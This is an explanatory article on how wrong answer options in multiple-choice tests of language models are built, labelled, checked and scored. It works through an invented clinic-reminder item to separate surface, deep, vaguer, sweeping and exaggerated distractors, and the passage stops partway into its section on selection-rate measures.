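# Surface and deep distractors in multiple-choice tests of language models, and whether models prefer abstract or exaggerated wrong answers

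## What a wrong option is, and how wrong options differ

Researchers often test language models with multiple-choice questions. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Testers give it a question and a few possible answers, then count how often it picks the correct one. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, say the format is widely used because it costs little and a computer can do the marking. MMLU, one of the best-known tests of this kind, covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

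What a multiple-choice test measures depends heavily on its wrong answers. A model that picks Rome as the capital of Italy shows almost no knowledge if the other options are vegetables, but shows more if they are Milan, Naples and Turin. Some wrong answers only repeat words from the question or the text. Others are close to the right answer in meaning but fail on one point, perhaps by claiming too much. A model may reject some kinds better than others, and may favour answers that claim more or are more general than the right one.

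### The parts of an item

An *item* is one multiple-choice question and its options. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of automatic methods for writing wrong options, divides an item into a *stem* (the question, or a sentence to complete), the *correct answer*, and the *distractors*, which are the wrong options. Some items also have supporting material, such as a passage or an image. In one of the survey's examples, the stem is "What eye part allows light to enter?", the correct answer is the pupil, and the distractors are the iris, the retina and the eyelid.

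A good distractor has to be wrong but plausible enough to tempt someone who does not know the answer. These requirements conflict, because the more similar a distractor is to the correct answer, the more likely it is to be defensible too. The survey describes a method that chose distractors by their similarity to the correct answer. For a question about the body's main source of energy, where the correct answer was "carbohydrate", it produced "glucose". Glucose is a carbohydrate, so the question had two defensible answers.

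Consider an invented item with this passage: in a three-month trial two city clinics sent text reminders, and missed appointments there fell from 20% to 15%. The stem is "Which statement does the passage support?", and the options are:

- **Correct answer:** Missed appointments fell at the two clinics.
- **Surface distractor:** Two clinics missed their appointments.
- **Deep distractor:** The clinics sent reminders because missed appointments had fallen.
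- **Abstract option:** Better communication makes public services work.
- **Exaggerated option:** Reminders almost ended missed appointments.

The surface distractor reuses nearly all the words of the correct answer, but in it the clinics, rather than the patients, miss appointments. The deep distractor includes the correct clinics, reminders and fall in missed appointments, but reverses the relation between them. The abstract option omits the two clinics and the three months. The exaggerated option overstates the fall, which was five percentage points, from 20% of appointments to 15%, or a quarter of the original rate.

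### Reading a model's choice

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers can use those probabilities directly or read what the model writes.

To use the probabilities, a tester puts a letter before each option, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token. The likeliest letter counts as the model's choice. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, used this method and rescaled the results so that they add up to one:

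$$P(i) = \frac{p(\ell_i)}{\sum_j p(\ell_j)}$$

Here $p(\ell_i)$ is the probability of the letter for option $i$. Suppose that in the clinic item a model gives 0.24 to the letter for the correct answer, 0.12 to the letter for the exaggerated option, and 0.04 to the other three letters together. These total 0.40, so the rescaled probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model has answered correctly, and the tester also learns that the exaggerated option came second.

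In that example, 0.60 of the original probability went to tokens that are not option letters, which can make the method misleading. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two failures. The model may be about to write a full sentence, such as "I believe the answer is A", so its most likely first token is not an option letter. Or an option letter may be likely because it is the first word of a sentence, as in "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is A but the answer is C. The paper's remedy is to write the start of the model's reply for it, with words such as "The correct option is:". Across the eight models tested, this raised accuracy by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points on average.

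Some testers score the whole text of each option instead of its letter. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a collection of advanced mathematics questions, adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens and then adjusts for length, because each added token lowers the sum and long options would otherwise look improbable. Scoring only the letter avoids this problem. Length matters here because a carefully limited finding can be much longer than a slogan.

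When a model writes its answer, the tester extracts the chosen option from the text. Testers must use this method for many commercial models because the companies do not release the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test on the morals of fables, could get probabilities for the option letters from GPT-4o, whose interface lists the 20 most likely tokens, but not from Claude 3.5 or Gemini Flash 2.0.

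The two readings can often disagree. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the most likely first letter and the written answer differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small and now old model. Its accuracy on MMLU was 41.0% when scored by written answer and 34.9% when scored by first letter.

Removing the list of options also changes the results. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned every option of about 89,000 questions into a plain statement and checked which statement each of 95 models rated most probable. Accuracy improved only slowly with model size, while accuracy with ordinary prompting rose steeply. When they scored options by likelihood with the question and the full list included, the results followed the same pattern as prompting. So a model that assigns high probability to a broad statement on its own would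 not necessarily pick that statement from a list.

A single pick is also weak evidence of a preference, whatever the method. Hanna and Feng rotated the order of the options in 1,140 MMLU questions. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 55%. A model that picks the exaggerated option once may be responding to the option's position in the list.

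### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 items like the clinic one correctly. Model A spreads its 40 errors evenly, ten to each kind of distractor. Model B chooses exaggerated options in 34 of its 40 errors. Although their scores are the same, Model B is much more worrying for anyone who wants a summary of a medical trial.

The spread of a class's wrong answers can help a teacher tell a shared misconception from guessing. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (Diener, Frick and Kriek, 2026) gives the example of twenty students, four of whom answer correctly. If the other sixteen all choose the same distractor, they probably share a misconception, which the teacher can address. If they split evenly over four distractors, they were probably guessing. The paper measures this spread with Shannon entropy, which is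 highest when wrong answers fall evenly on all the distractors and lowest when they all fall on one. It checks the idea against a standard physics test for which earlier researchers had documented students' misconceptions through interviews. On the questions with the most concentrated errors, most wrong answers matched the documented misconception.

That evidence comes from students, who are only a rough guide to models. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found moderate correlations between the probabilities that models give to wrong options and how often students choose them. Models' errors do cluster, though. *VakyArth* (2026), which tests the understanding of implied meaning in Indian languages, includes distractors that interpret a remark literally. When models got such an item wrong, they chose the literal distractor 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance,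 a pattern that accuracy scores can't show.

However, a cluster of errors does not show why models made them. An option may draw errors through its meaning, length or position, and a type of distractor that appears often in a test will collect more errors for that reason alone. Two measures help in interpreting the counts. The *selection rate* is how often models choose a type of distractor divided by how often the test offers it, and the *error share* is the fraction of wrong answers that fall on that type.

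### Closeness and direction

Descriptions of distractors often conflate how close an option is to the correct answer with the direction in which it is wrong.

The terms "surface" and "deep" refer to closeness. A *surface distractor* shares words, names or form with the passage or the correct answer, but not the meaning the question asks for. A *deep distractor* is close in meaning but gets a relation, a condition or an inference wrong. Direction refers to how an option departs from the correct answer. The option may be too literal, too general or too strong. Some errors have none of these directions. For example, the deep distractor in the clinic item reverses the relation by making the fall the reason for the reminders.

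Because the two questions are separate, a writer can vary one and hold the other still. Here are four more wrong options for the clinic passage:

| | Too general | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Surface** | Clinics miss appointments. | The two clinics ended their appointments. |
| **Deep** | Text reminders reduce missed appointments everywhere. | Missed appointments fell by half at the two clinics. |

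If a model rejects both options in the top row and accepts both in the bottom row, closeness is the more likely cause of its errors. If it rejects both options on the left and accepts both on the right, strength is the more likely cause. An experiment that compares only a surface option of no particular strength with a deep and exaggerated one cannot show which of the two caused the errors.

The clinic passage contains no irony or hint, so it leaves no room for an option that is too literal. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a test of conversational understanding in English and Chinese, gives the example of a remark that the kitchen is a bit warm, which may be a request to open a window. An option saying that the speaker is only reporting the temperature would be a *literal distractor*. It counts as a surface distractor because it keeps to the wording and misses the point, but it is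 a good reading of the sentence in isolation, so it is harder to reject than an option that only shares vocabulary. The human participants in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) mostly chose the correct answer, occasionally the literal one, and rarely the options based on shared words or loose associations. Literal distractors should therefore be counted separately.

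Researchers have not settled on names for the types of wrong option. Cao and colleagues sort them into four groups: literal; wrong-pragmatic, for an incorrect non-literal reading; associative, for an answer with only a superficial link to the scene; and non-sequitur. Their wrong-pragmatic group is the closest to deep distractors. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (Tang, Sundar and colleagues, 2025), which deals with exams such as the SAT and TOEFL, uses the labels direct contradiction, out of scope, partial truth and calculation error. It defines a partial truth as an option that quotes the text accurately but misapplies it, and detects it largely by its overlap in wording with the passage. Many of these options will therefore be surface distractors, although the label suggests deep ones. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, uses "partially valid"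 for the answers that human question writers marked in advance as the strongest distractors. In likelihood scoring, those answers beat the correct one about two-thirds of the time. Pooling the two studies because of their similar labels would mix different kinds of wrong option.

*The Impossible Test* (Noever and McKee, 2024) has the longest list, with fourteen types of distractor. Some types describe how close a distractor is to the right answer, such as "surface similarity" ("proteins" for "protons") and "close alternatives" ("oxygen" where the answer is "ozone"). Others describe the direction in which it differs, such as "too broad or narrow" and "opposites or extremes". The paper assigns each distractor only one type, although a distractor can easily be both a close alternative and an extreme one.

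### Vaguer options and sweeping options

Noever and McKee give "All mammals are warm-blooded" as an example of an option that is too broad. It is true as a general statement about mammals, so whether it is a wrong answer depends on the question. Whether an option is abstract also depends on the question, because an *abstract option* is one stated more generally than the correct answer. An option can be more general in two opposite ways.

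An option can be *vaguer*. Take "Attendance changed somewhere." If missed appointments fell at the two clinics, then attendance changed somewhere, and no situation exists in which the correct answer is true and this option false. Or an option can be *sweeping*, like "Missed appointments fall wherever clinics send reminders." This extends the result to clinics that were never in the trial. Call the sweeping option $S$, the correct answer $C$ and the vaguer option $V$. Given that the two clinics did send reminders, each statement implies the next, and the probabilities must follow:

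$$S \Rightarrow C \Rightarrow V, \qquad P(S) \le P(C) \le P(V)$$

The passage establishes $C$, which implies $V$. It does not establish $S$, because three months at two clinics cannot show what happens at every clinic.

If the stem is "Which statement does the passage support?", the vaguer option is also correct, and a model that picks it has made no logical error. The tester could mark that option down as uninformative, though still true, if the stem were "Which statement best summarises the result?" Only the sweeping option is plainly wrong under both stems.

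How a true but vaguer option is marked matters, because models do not treat correct options equally. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that when a list has two or more correct options, the probabilities of the likeliest and least likely of them differ by an average of 55 to 74 percentage points. The study did not compare vaguer options with specific ones, so it cannot show which a model would favour. But it does suggest that an item with a vaguer option could produce what looks like a strong preference, in either direction, between two true statements. A tester who had marked one of them wrong would then record a bias, or the absence of one, without good grounds.

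*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) studies the summaries that models write, not the options they choose, but its categories can describe sweeping options more exactly. A conclusion is *restricted* if it is quantified, in the past tense and descriptive. It is *generalised* if it drops the quantifier and applies to a whole category, moves into the present tense, or recommends an action. The correct answer in the clinic item is restricted because it is in the past tense and limited to two clinics. "Better communication makes public services work" drops both limits, and also broadens reminders to communication and clinics to public services. "Clinics should send text reminders" would be generalised because it recommends an action.

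Their standard of comparison is the source text. A broad conclusion misreports a text that did not draw it, even if other evidence justifies the conclusion. The same standard suits the clinic item. Reminders may well work at most clinics, and a model's training data may have included good evidence for that, but the stem is about what this passage supports. If the stem were only "Which statement is true?", a model could reasonably use that outside evidence to choose the broader claim.

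It is not always possible to tell from the wording alone whether an option is vaguer or sweeping. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a sentence like "children like sweets" can refer to some, most or all children. "Missed appointments fall when clinics send reminders" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that this sometimes happens, the trial is an example and the option is true, but if it means that this happens as a rule, two clinics are far too few to support it.

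The distinction matters for any claim that models "prefer abstract answers". A model that favours vaguer options is being cautious, perhaps uselessly so, while one that favours sweeping options is overclaiming. A single count of abstract choices would combine these nearly opposite habits.

Exaggerated options overclaim in degree, certainty or extent, while sweeping options overclaim in the range of cases they cover. In the clinic item, a reader can reject the exaggerated claim that reminders almost ended missed appointments as false, because patients still missed 15% of their appointments. The reader can reject the sweeping claim that better communication makes public services work only as unsupported, because the passage doesn't show whether it is true.

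## How to write each kind of wrong option

Most kinds of wrong option start from the correct answer and change one thing. In the clinic item, the correct answer is "Missed appointments fell at the two clinics". Each distractor should differ from that sentence in one respect, and the writer should note which.

### Surface distractors

The easiest way to write a wrong option is to reuse words from the correct answer. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) introduced SciQ, 13,679 science questions that paid online workers wrote with help from a program. One question asks for the least dangerous radioactive decay. The correct answer is alpha decay, and the distractors are beta decay, gamma decay and zeta decay. Zeta decay does not exist, but it copies the pattern of a Greek letter followed by "decay", so a student who remembers only the pattern may fall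 for it. Beta and gamma decay are real, so a student has to know something about radiation to reject them.

The program learned from real exam questions which expressions make good distractors. Some of its features measure surface similarity, such as shared words, matching endings and edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one expression into another). Others measure similarity in meaning. For example, "liver" is a plausible distractor for the correct answer "heart" because both are organs.

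A writer can also search a whole text for a wrong option that resembles the correct answer in form. *LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test made from published grammars of 18 languages. The model sees a sentence with one word missing and chooses between four words, each with a gloss, a short label for its meaning and grammatical function. To find one of the distractors, a program searches for the gloss that shares the longest unbroken run of characters with the correct one but has a different grammatical function. The paper's English example is "walk-ed" and "walk-ing".

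Whether such an option is wrong depends on what else the model is given. At one of LingGym's four difficulty levels, the model gets only the sentence, and a past form and a progressive form might both fit the gap. The other three levels add, in turn, glosses of the surrounding words, an explanation from the grammar book, and a translation, any of which may show which form is correct.

In the clinic item, the wrong option "Missed payments fell at the two clinics" shares the string "ments fell at the two clinics" with the correct answer, but the passage does not mention payments.

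For a literal distractor, the writer takes a remark that means something other than what it states and offers its literal meaning as an answer option, as Cao and colleagues did with the warm kitchen.

The last surface method is to borrow answers from other items. In *Programming with Data*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use language models to turn textbooks into training questions and tests. For the training questions, they let the model take distractors from unrelated facts. Their example asks for the main function of the diaphragm, and one wrong option is "Decreases blood pressure". Anyone who knows the diaphragm is involved in breathing can reject it. LingGym stays closer to the topic by borrowing a word from the same chapter of the grammar.

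Borrowing the answer to another question about the same passage risks adding a second correct option. For example, "The clinics sent text reminders" answers a question about what the clinics sent, but it would also be correct under the stem "Which statement does the passage support?" A sentence from an item about a different trial, such as "Late arrivals fell at the two schools", avoids this problem.

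### Deep distractors

One way to make a deep distractor is to combine correct facts wrongly. Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *SEABED*, tested how well models reason about recorded speech in Indonesian, Thai and Malay. For conversations of seven to twenty-three minutes, they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write questions with ten options each, following a detailed procedure:

1. Choose an answer that joins two or more facts from distant parts of the conversation.
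2. For each part of the answer, list the alternatives that speakers actually mentioned.
3. Write the correct option with the true pairing.
4. Write each distractor by keeping one part and swapping another for a different entry from the same list.

One of the resulting questions asks how two speakers differ in how they get strong savoury flavours. The correct option is that the caller relies on instant seasoning packets while the receiver combines fresh aromatics from scratch. A distractor swaps the two speakers. A model that has picked out both facts but lost track of who said what has no way to tell which of the two options is correct.

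Rajgarhia and colleagues also require every swapped-in fact to be a possible answer to the question and to fit any position it could occupy. If a question pairs three remedies with three groups of patients, and each remedy suits only one group, a model with medical knowledge can work out the pairs without listening. The writer must also name the mistake that would lead a listener to the option, such as attaching a later remark to an earlier speaker. Every distinctive word in the correct option must appear in at least three distractors, so that models can't find the answer by matching keywords.

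The clinic passage has only a few facts, but recombining them can produce the wrong option "Patients missed 15% of appointments before the trial and 20% during it."

Relations between facts can go wrong in several ways. *V2P-Bench* (2025), a test of video understanding, lists the types that its distractors use. In a role reversal, the cameraman kneads the dough and the assistant cleans the table, when in the video they did the opposite. In a step inversion, "plant then pass" becomes "pass then plant". For causes, the list gives the example of a girl who covers her ears because there are too many mice, with a distractor that blames neighbours who are renovating. This option replaces the cause and does not reverse it. The difference is easier to see if a fact is written as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. For the clinics, $s$ is the reminders, $r$ is "reduced" and $o$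 is missed appointments:

| Change | Triple | Option |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | $(o, r, s)$ | The fall in missed appointments reduced the number of reminders. |
| Invert | $(s, \bar{r}, o)$ | The reminders increased missed appointments. |
| Replace | $(s', r, o)$ | Longer opening hours reduced missed appointments. |

Pan and colleagues store textbook knowledge as triples like these and join them into chains of reasoning. They make distractors by inverting a relation ("promotes" becomes "inhibits"), swapping a concept for a neighbouring one, or cutting a chain off before its conclusion. Their prompt separately lists reversed causality, steps in the wrong order, and the right outcome with the wrong explanation.

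The same prompt includes options that leave out a necessary condition. A distractor from their test on a trade dispute comes close to this. The United States had proposed an alternative to a Japanese testing rule, and the distractor describes the proposal accurately but presents it as the ruling of the World Trade Organization panel. The panel would have had to adopt the proposal to make it a ruling, and it had not done so.

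Leaving out a condition can also make an option claim more. "If a clinic sends reminders and its patients read them, missed appointments fall" is a stronger claim without the part about reading, because it then also covers clinics whose patients don't read the reminders. In symbols, $A \Rightarrow C$ implies $(A \wedge B) \Rightarrow C$, but not the other way round. So a missing-condition option is often also a sweeping one, and a writer who wants to separate the two kinds has to label it as both.

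Wrong options can also come from known misconceptions. *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with distractors that only change how the answer looks. If the correct answer is 4/3, flipping the sign gives −4/3, but a teacher learns little about what went wrong when a student picks it. For $\frac{1}{3} \div \frac{1}{2}$, the correct answer is 2/3, and a student who forgets to turn the second fraction upside down gets 1/6, so a teacher who sees 1/6 has a good idea of what the mistake was.

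Readers of the clinic passage might mistake the fall of five percentage points for a fall of 5%. "Missed appointments fell by 5%" would be a poor distractor because many people say this when they mean percentage points. "For every 20 appointments that patients used to miss, they now missed 19" can only mean a fall of 5%. It also understates the fall, so it could serve as a deep distractor that does not exaggerate.

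The last method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or images so that similar ones get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, which is highest, at 1, when they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

LingGym takes one distractor from the gloss most similar to the correct one. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (Ghosh, Liu and Jiang, 2026) adds safeguards against synonyms. Its test, ViMET, has 2,000 images that suggest a concept without showing it directly. For an image in which an elderly man, an hourglass and a child in the sand suggest age, the distractors are recuperation, contentment and disability.

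Ghosh and colleagues find distractors like these by looking for concepts whose images resemble the target image and for related words in ConceptNet, a network of everyday associations. They then remove synonyms and any word whose embedding is too similar to the answer's. A further filter selects words that connect to the answer only through an intermediate concept. People answered 86.9% of the questions correctly and the best model 65.9%, so people also judge most of the distractors that survive the filters to be wrong. The figures do not show how many of the human errors, about 13% of answers, came from options that a reasonable person could defend.

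### One hop too far

SEABED requires that when the listener must infer something no speaker states, the distractors include the literal reading and an inference that "goes one hop too far". A hop is one step of reasoning from the evidence.

The clinic passage needs an extra sentence to show this. Suppose someone asks a clinic manager whether the reminders helped, and the manager replies that the waiting room has needed more chairs. The stem is "What did the manager mean?", and the options are:

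- **Literal distractor:** The waiting room had needed more chairs.
- **Correct answer:** The reminders had helped, because more patients were turning up.
- **One hop too far:** The clinic would soon have to move to a larger building.

The literal distractor is true but wrong, only because the question is about what the manager meant. Nothing in the remark supports the over-interpretation, which may also be false. An item with both can show whether a model tends to read too little or too much into a text. Pan and colleagues' method of cutting a chain short produces a different option, "More patients were turning up", which is close to the answer but incomplete.

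The SEABED rule would be more useful for this purpose if the test recorded the type of each option. Rajgarhia and colleagues have the model write a one-line explanation of the distractors for each question, but not label each option. Anyone who wanted to compare the number of literal choices with the number of over-interpretations would have to label the options first.

### Abstract and exaggerated options

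Pan and colleagues also prompt for overgeneralisation, which they define as a correct principle "applied too broadly", but they don't specify how broadly. A model might write one option that extends a result from two clinics to a city and another that extends it to all human behaviour, and both would be labelled overgeneralisation.

A writer can control how far a wrong option is from the correct answer by changing the correct answer one step at a time and keeping everything else fixed. Each column below starts from the correct answer, "Missed appointments fell at the two clinics."

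| Step | Vaguer | Sweeping | Exaggerated in degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed appointments fell somewhere. | Missed appointments fall at every city clinic that sends reminders. | Missed appointments fell by at least a third at the two clinics. |
| 2 | Attendance improved somewhere. | Missed appointments fall at every clinic that sends reminders. | Missed appointments fell by at least half at the two clinics. |
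| 3 | Attendance changed somewhere. | Missed appointments fall in every public service that sends reminders. | Missed appointments fell by at least nine-tenths at the two clinics. |

In the vaguer column, each statement follows from the one above it, and all three are true. In the other two columns, each statement implies the one above it, so the claims get larger and the evidence supports them less. The tester can use a different step in each version of the item to find where a model starts rejecting the claim. WordNet, the dictionary-like database behind some of Welbl and colleagues' features, can supply steps for single words because it links each noun to broader ones, such as "heart" to "organ".

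Certainty should have its own scale, separate from the degree column. "The reminders may have helped" is a fair comment on the passage. "The reminders helped" overstates the evidence, because the passage has no comparison with clinics that sent no reminders, and "The trial proved that reminders work" overstates it further.

### Absolute words

Every sentence in the sweeping column contains "every", so that nobody can read it as a claim about only some clinics. But the word can also reveal that the option is wrong, and test writers have long been advised to avoid such words.

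Much of this advice comes from a list of 19 item-writing flaws that educators use to check exams. The version in *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods* (2023) advises against using "never", "always" and "all" in the options. Students know that options with these words are "almost always false", so they can eliminate them without knowing the subject. Two trained raters who applied the list to student-written questions agreed in every case on whether an item contained absolute terms. *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (2024) extends the rule to the question text, and both versions also count vague terms as a flaw. *BenchMarker* (2026) applies the same 19 rules to tests of language models, and gives "mostly" as an example of an ambiguous term.

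As a precaution, Welbl and colleagues filtered out sentences with words such as "never", "nothing" and "definitely" from textbook passages before showing the passages to their question writers.

These sources give a rule and a reason for it, but they do not measure how often models reject an option because it contains the word "always". It is plausible that models, like students, have learned to do this, since their training data contain many exams, but the rule is not evidence that they have.

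A complete ban would also make it hard to study exaggeration, which often depends on these words. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the language knowledge behind early reading lessons, has a more useful rule. It forbids "always", "never" and "only" when they appear in the distractors alone. It also requires hedging to match across all four options, so that "typically" or "often" cannot reveal the correct answer. The same principle applies to length and style.

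In the clinic item, the correct answer could be reworded as "Taking every clinic in the trial together, missed appointments fell." "Every" would then appear in both a true option and a false one, so a model could not use the word to tell them apart. The degree column avoids the problem by using numbers, as in "by at least half," which is precise and, for this passage, false.

### How language models write distractors

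Language models wrote the distractors in many of the tests in this section. Zengaffinen and colleagues studied how models do this. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 to write three distractors for each of 429 school mathematics problems. They then had GPT-4.1 label each passage in 240 of the models' reasoning traces by its function, and checked the labels on 32 traces by hand.

The models usually worked in the same order. With the fraction problem above as an illustration, it runs like this:

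1. Interpret the task: three wrong answers to $\frac{1}{3} \div \frac{1}{2}$.
2. Solve the problem correctly: 2/3.
3. Describe a mistake: the student forgets to turn the second fraction upside down.
4. Carry out the mistake: $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}$.
5. State the result: 1/6.
6. Judge whether a student would plausibly choose it.
7. Repeat for other mistakes and select the final three.

DeepSeek solved the whole problem before proposing distractors in 92.5% of traces, and GLM did so in 97.8%. In about three-quarters of those traces, the model then departed from the correct solution at one particular step. Only about 3% of samples simply altered how the answer looked. Solving the problem first and then introducing an error is close to what specialists in test design recommend, although nobody had told the models to work this way. The models sometimes went back to reconsider, and they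 did not write out every step for every mistake.

Reasoning made the biggest difference to whether the options were wrong at all. When DeepSeek had to answer immediately, an average of 0.39 of its three distractors per problem turned out to be the correct answer. With reasoning, the figure fell to 0.02. Its distractors also came closer to those of human experts. The measure is the share of the experts' distractors, $Z$, that also appear among the model's, $\hat{Z}$:

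$$\text{match} = \frac{|Z \cap \hat{Z}|}{|Z|}$$

The share of the experts' distractors that the models matched rose from 0.34 without reasoning to 0.52 with it, or from about one in three to about one and a half. The score of 0.52 understates the models' ability, because experts do not list every reasonable mistake. When Zengaffinen and colleagues told DeepSeek which mistake to make, 92% of its answers were consistent with that mistake, but only 62% matched an expert's distractor for the same mistake.

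The models' weak points were solving the problem and selecting the final distractors. Telling DeepSeek the correct answer raised the match from 0.52 to 0.56, so some bad distractors came from wrong solutions. In 30 problems where the match was low, the models discarded nearly one good distractor per problem during the final selection. A detailed procedure in the prompt brought no significant improvement.

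The practical lesson for someone writing items like the clinic one is to give the model the correct answer, ask for more distractors than the item needs, and have a person choose among them. It is less clear how far the rest applies to such items, because in arithmetic a model can check that 1/6 is not 2/3, but it has no equally simple way to check that a sentence about a clinic trial is unsupported.

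### Labelling the mistake behind each option

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, give every distractor a label for the misunderstanding it represents. Their test has 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, each in English and Igbo, with three distractors per question. The 888 distractors fall into four categories:

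| Category | What the option does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Western Default | Explains Igbo culture through Western assumptions | 292 |
| Shallow Description | Recognises surface patterns without the deeper meaning | 256 |
| Ethnolinguistic Substitution | Puts a Yoruba or Hausa practice in place of the Igbo one | 174 |
| Pan-African Generalisation | Uses a broad African stereotype | 166 |

The writer of each question assigned the labels while drafting it. Reviewers then discussed the question together and confirmed or changed the labels, and native speakers checked the whole item. The stored item includes the label of each wrong option, so a tester can count a model's choices by category. These counts need to be compared with chance, because a model that picked wrong options at random would choose a Western Default 33% of the time and a Pan-African Generalisation 19% of the time.

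Joint review settles disagreements well, but it does not measure how often people would disagree if they worked alone. That rate would be useful here because each distractor gets exactly one label, and some could take two. For example, a generalisation about Africa may also be a shallow description.

A wrong option written to have one property can accidentally have a second, as one published option does. An Igbo proverb teaches that people share resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. The Western Default option says that resources must be "strictly divided into equal individual portions" to promote "absolute egalitarianism". It replaces the Igbo family with Western individualism, as intended, but it is also extreme, so a model could reject it for the words "strictly" and "absolute" without knowing anything about Igbo families. "People should share resources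 equally between individuals" would test the cultural assumption alone.

Extreme wording may partly explain why seven of the eight models answered at least 96% of the English questions correctly. GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87% of the time across English and Igbo prompts, but when a native speaker marked the models' own explanations on a sample of 59 questions, GPT-4o mini gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Part of this gap arises because explaining is harder than choosing, but distractors that were easy to recognise as wrong would widen it.

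### Checking that each wrong option is wrong

Distractors written by a model still need to be checked, because the model can fail to follow its instructions. *MMAR* (2025), a test of audio understanding, tells the model that writes its distractors to make them plausible but factually incorrect. Rajgarhia and colleagues tell theirs to discard any question with two defensible answers. They also ran automated checks on their questions, but left systematic human validation for later.

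The most direct check is to give the passage and the options to at least two people who did not write the item and do not know the intended answer. Working separately, they mark each option as supported, contradicted or neither. The tester can then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

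Here $p_o$ is the share of options on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The two raters agreed perfectly about absolute words (kappa = 1.00), but less about whether an item was ambiguous or unclear (kappa = 0.66). Ambiguity is harder to spot than a word like "never", so one careful reader is not enough to check for it.

For a large test, the tester can set a similarity threshold and have people first review the distractors that are closest to the correct answer. The tester should not reject distractors on the threshold alone. "Missed appointments rose at the two clinics" differs from the correct answer by one word and is false, while "The two clinics had fewer no-shows" shares much less of its wording and is true. Ghosh and colleagues' filter, which automatically removes the most similar words, suits single concepts better than whole sentences.

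*BizCompass* (2026), a test of business knowledge, follows the common rule that options must be mutually exclusive. Taken strictly, this rule would exclude every abstract option, because an option can be vaguer or more sweeping than the correct answer and still be true. A test of abstraction needs a looser rule that allows options that are true but less precise, as long as only one option satisfies the stem.

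A vaguer option can then count as wrong only under a stem such as "Which statement best summarises the result?", and only if annotators independently prefer the more precise one. Such preferences can be unreliable. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) tests close reading, the detailed analysis of literary texts, with questions built from university students' essays. Some questions ask which feature or context matters most in a passage, and the wrong options are earlier questions' answers that the test treats as less significant.

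An instructor had checked that less reasonable answers were possible for each correct one, but three experienced readers still averaged only 28.8% on ranking features and 25.1% on ranking contexts, below the 37.7% and 33.3% that random choice scored. The readers scored 75%, 0% and 0% on ranking features, which suggests that each saw only a few of these questions. Still, the results are no evidence that readers agree on which of several true answers is best.

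When native speakers could not agree on an item in the Igbo test, Uzor and colleagues revised or removed it. The same policy, with the stem "Which statement does the passage support?", gives these decisions for the clinic item:

| Option | Judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments fell at the two clinics. | Not supported | Keep |
| Patients missed 15% of appointments before the trial and 20% during it. | Contradicted | Keep |
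| Missed appointments fall at every clinic that sends reminders. | Not supported | Keep |
| Missed appointments fell by at least half at the two clinics. | Contradicted | Keep |
| Attendance improved somewhere. | Supported, but less precise | Remove, or change the stem |
| Missed appointments fell by a quarter at the two clinics. | Supported, and more precise | Remove |
| Missed appointments fell at each of the two clinics. | Unclear | Rewrite |

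The last option looks like a paraphrase of the correct answer, but the passage gives only one figure for the two clinics together, so one clinic might have improved a lot while the other got slightly worse. The correct answer is slightly ambiguous in the same way, and rewording it as "Missed appointments fell across the two clinics combined" would fix that.

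## How to measure which wrong options a model picks

Once each distractor has a label and readers have confirmed that it is wrong, a tester can count a model's errors by type and calculate each type's selection rate and error share. The types can rank in opposite orders on these two measures.

### Selection rate and error share

Let $n_t$ be the number of times a model picks a distractor of type $t$, $m_t$ the number of distractors of that type in the test, and $W$ the model's total number of wrong answers. Then:

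$$\text{selection rate}_t = \frac{n_t}{m_t}, \qquad \text{error share}_t = \frac{n_t}{W}$$

Both need a chance baseline. Suppose that whenever the model gets an item wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the item's distractors. If item $i$ has $D_i$ distractors, of which $d_{it}$ are of type $t$, the expected number of picks is:

$$E_t = \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{d_{it}}{D_i}$$

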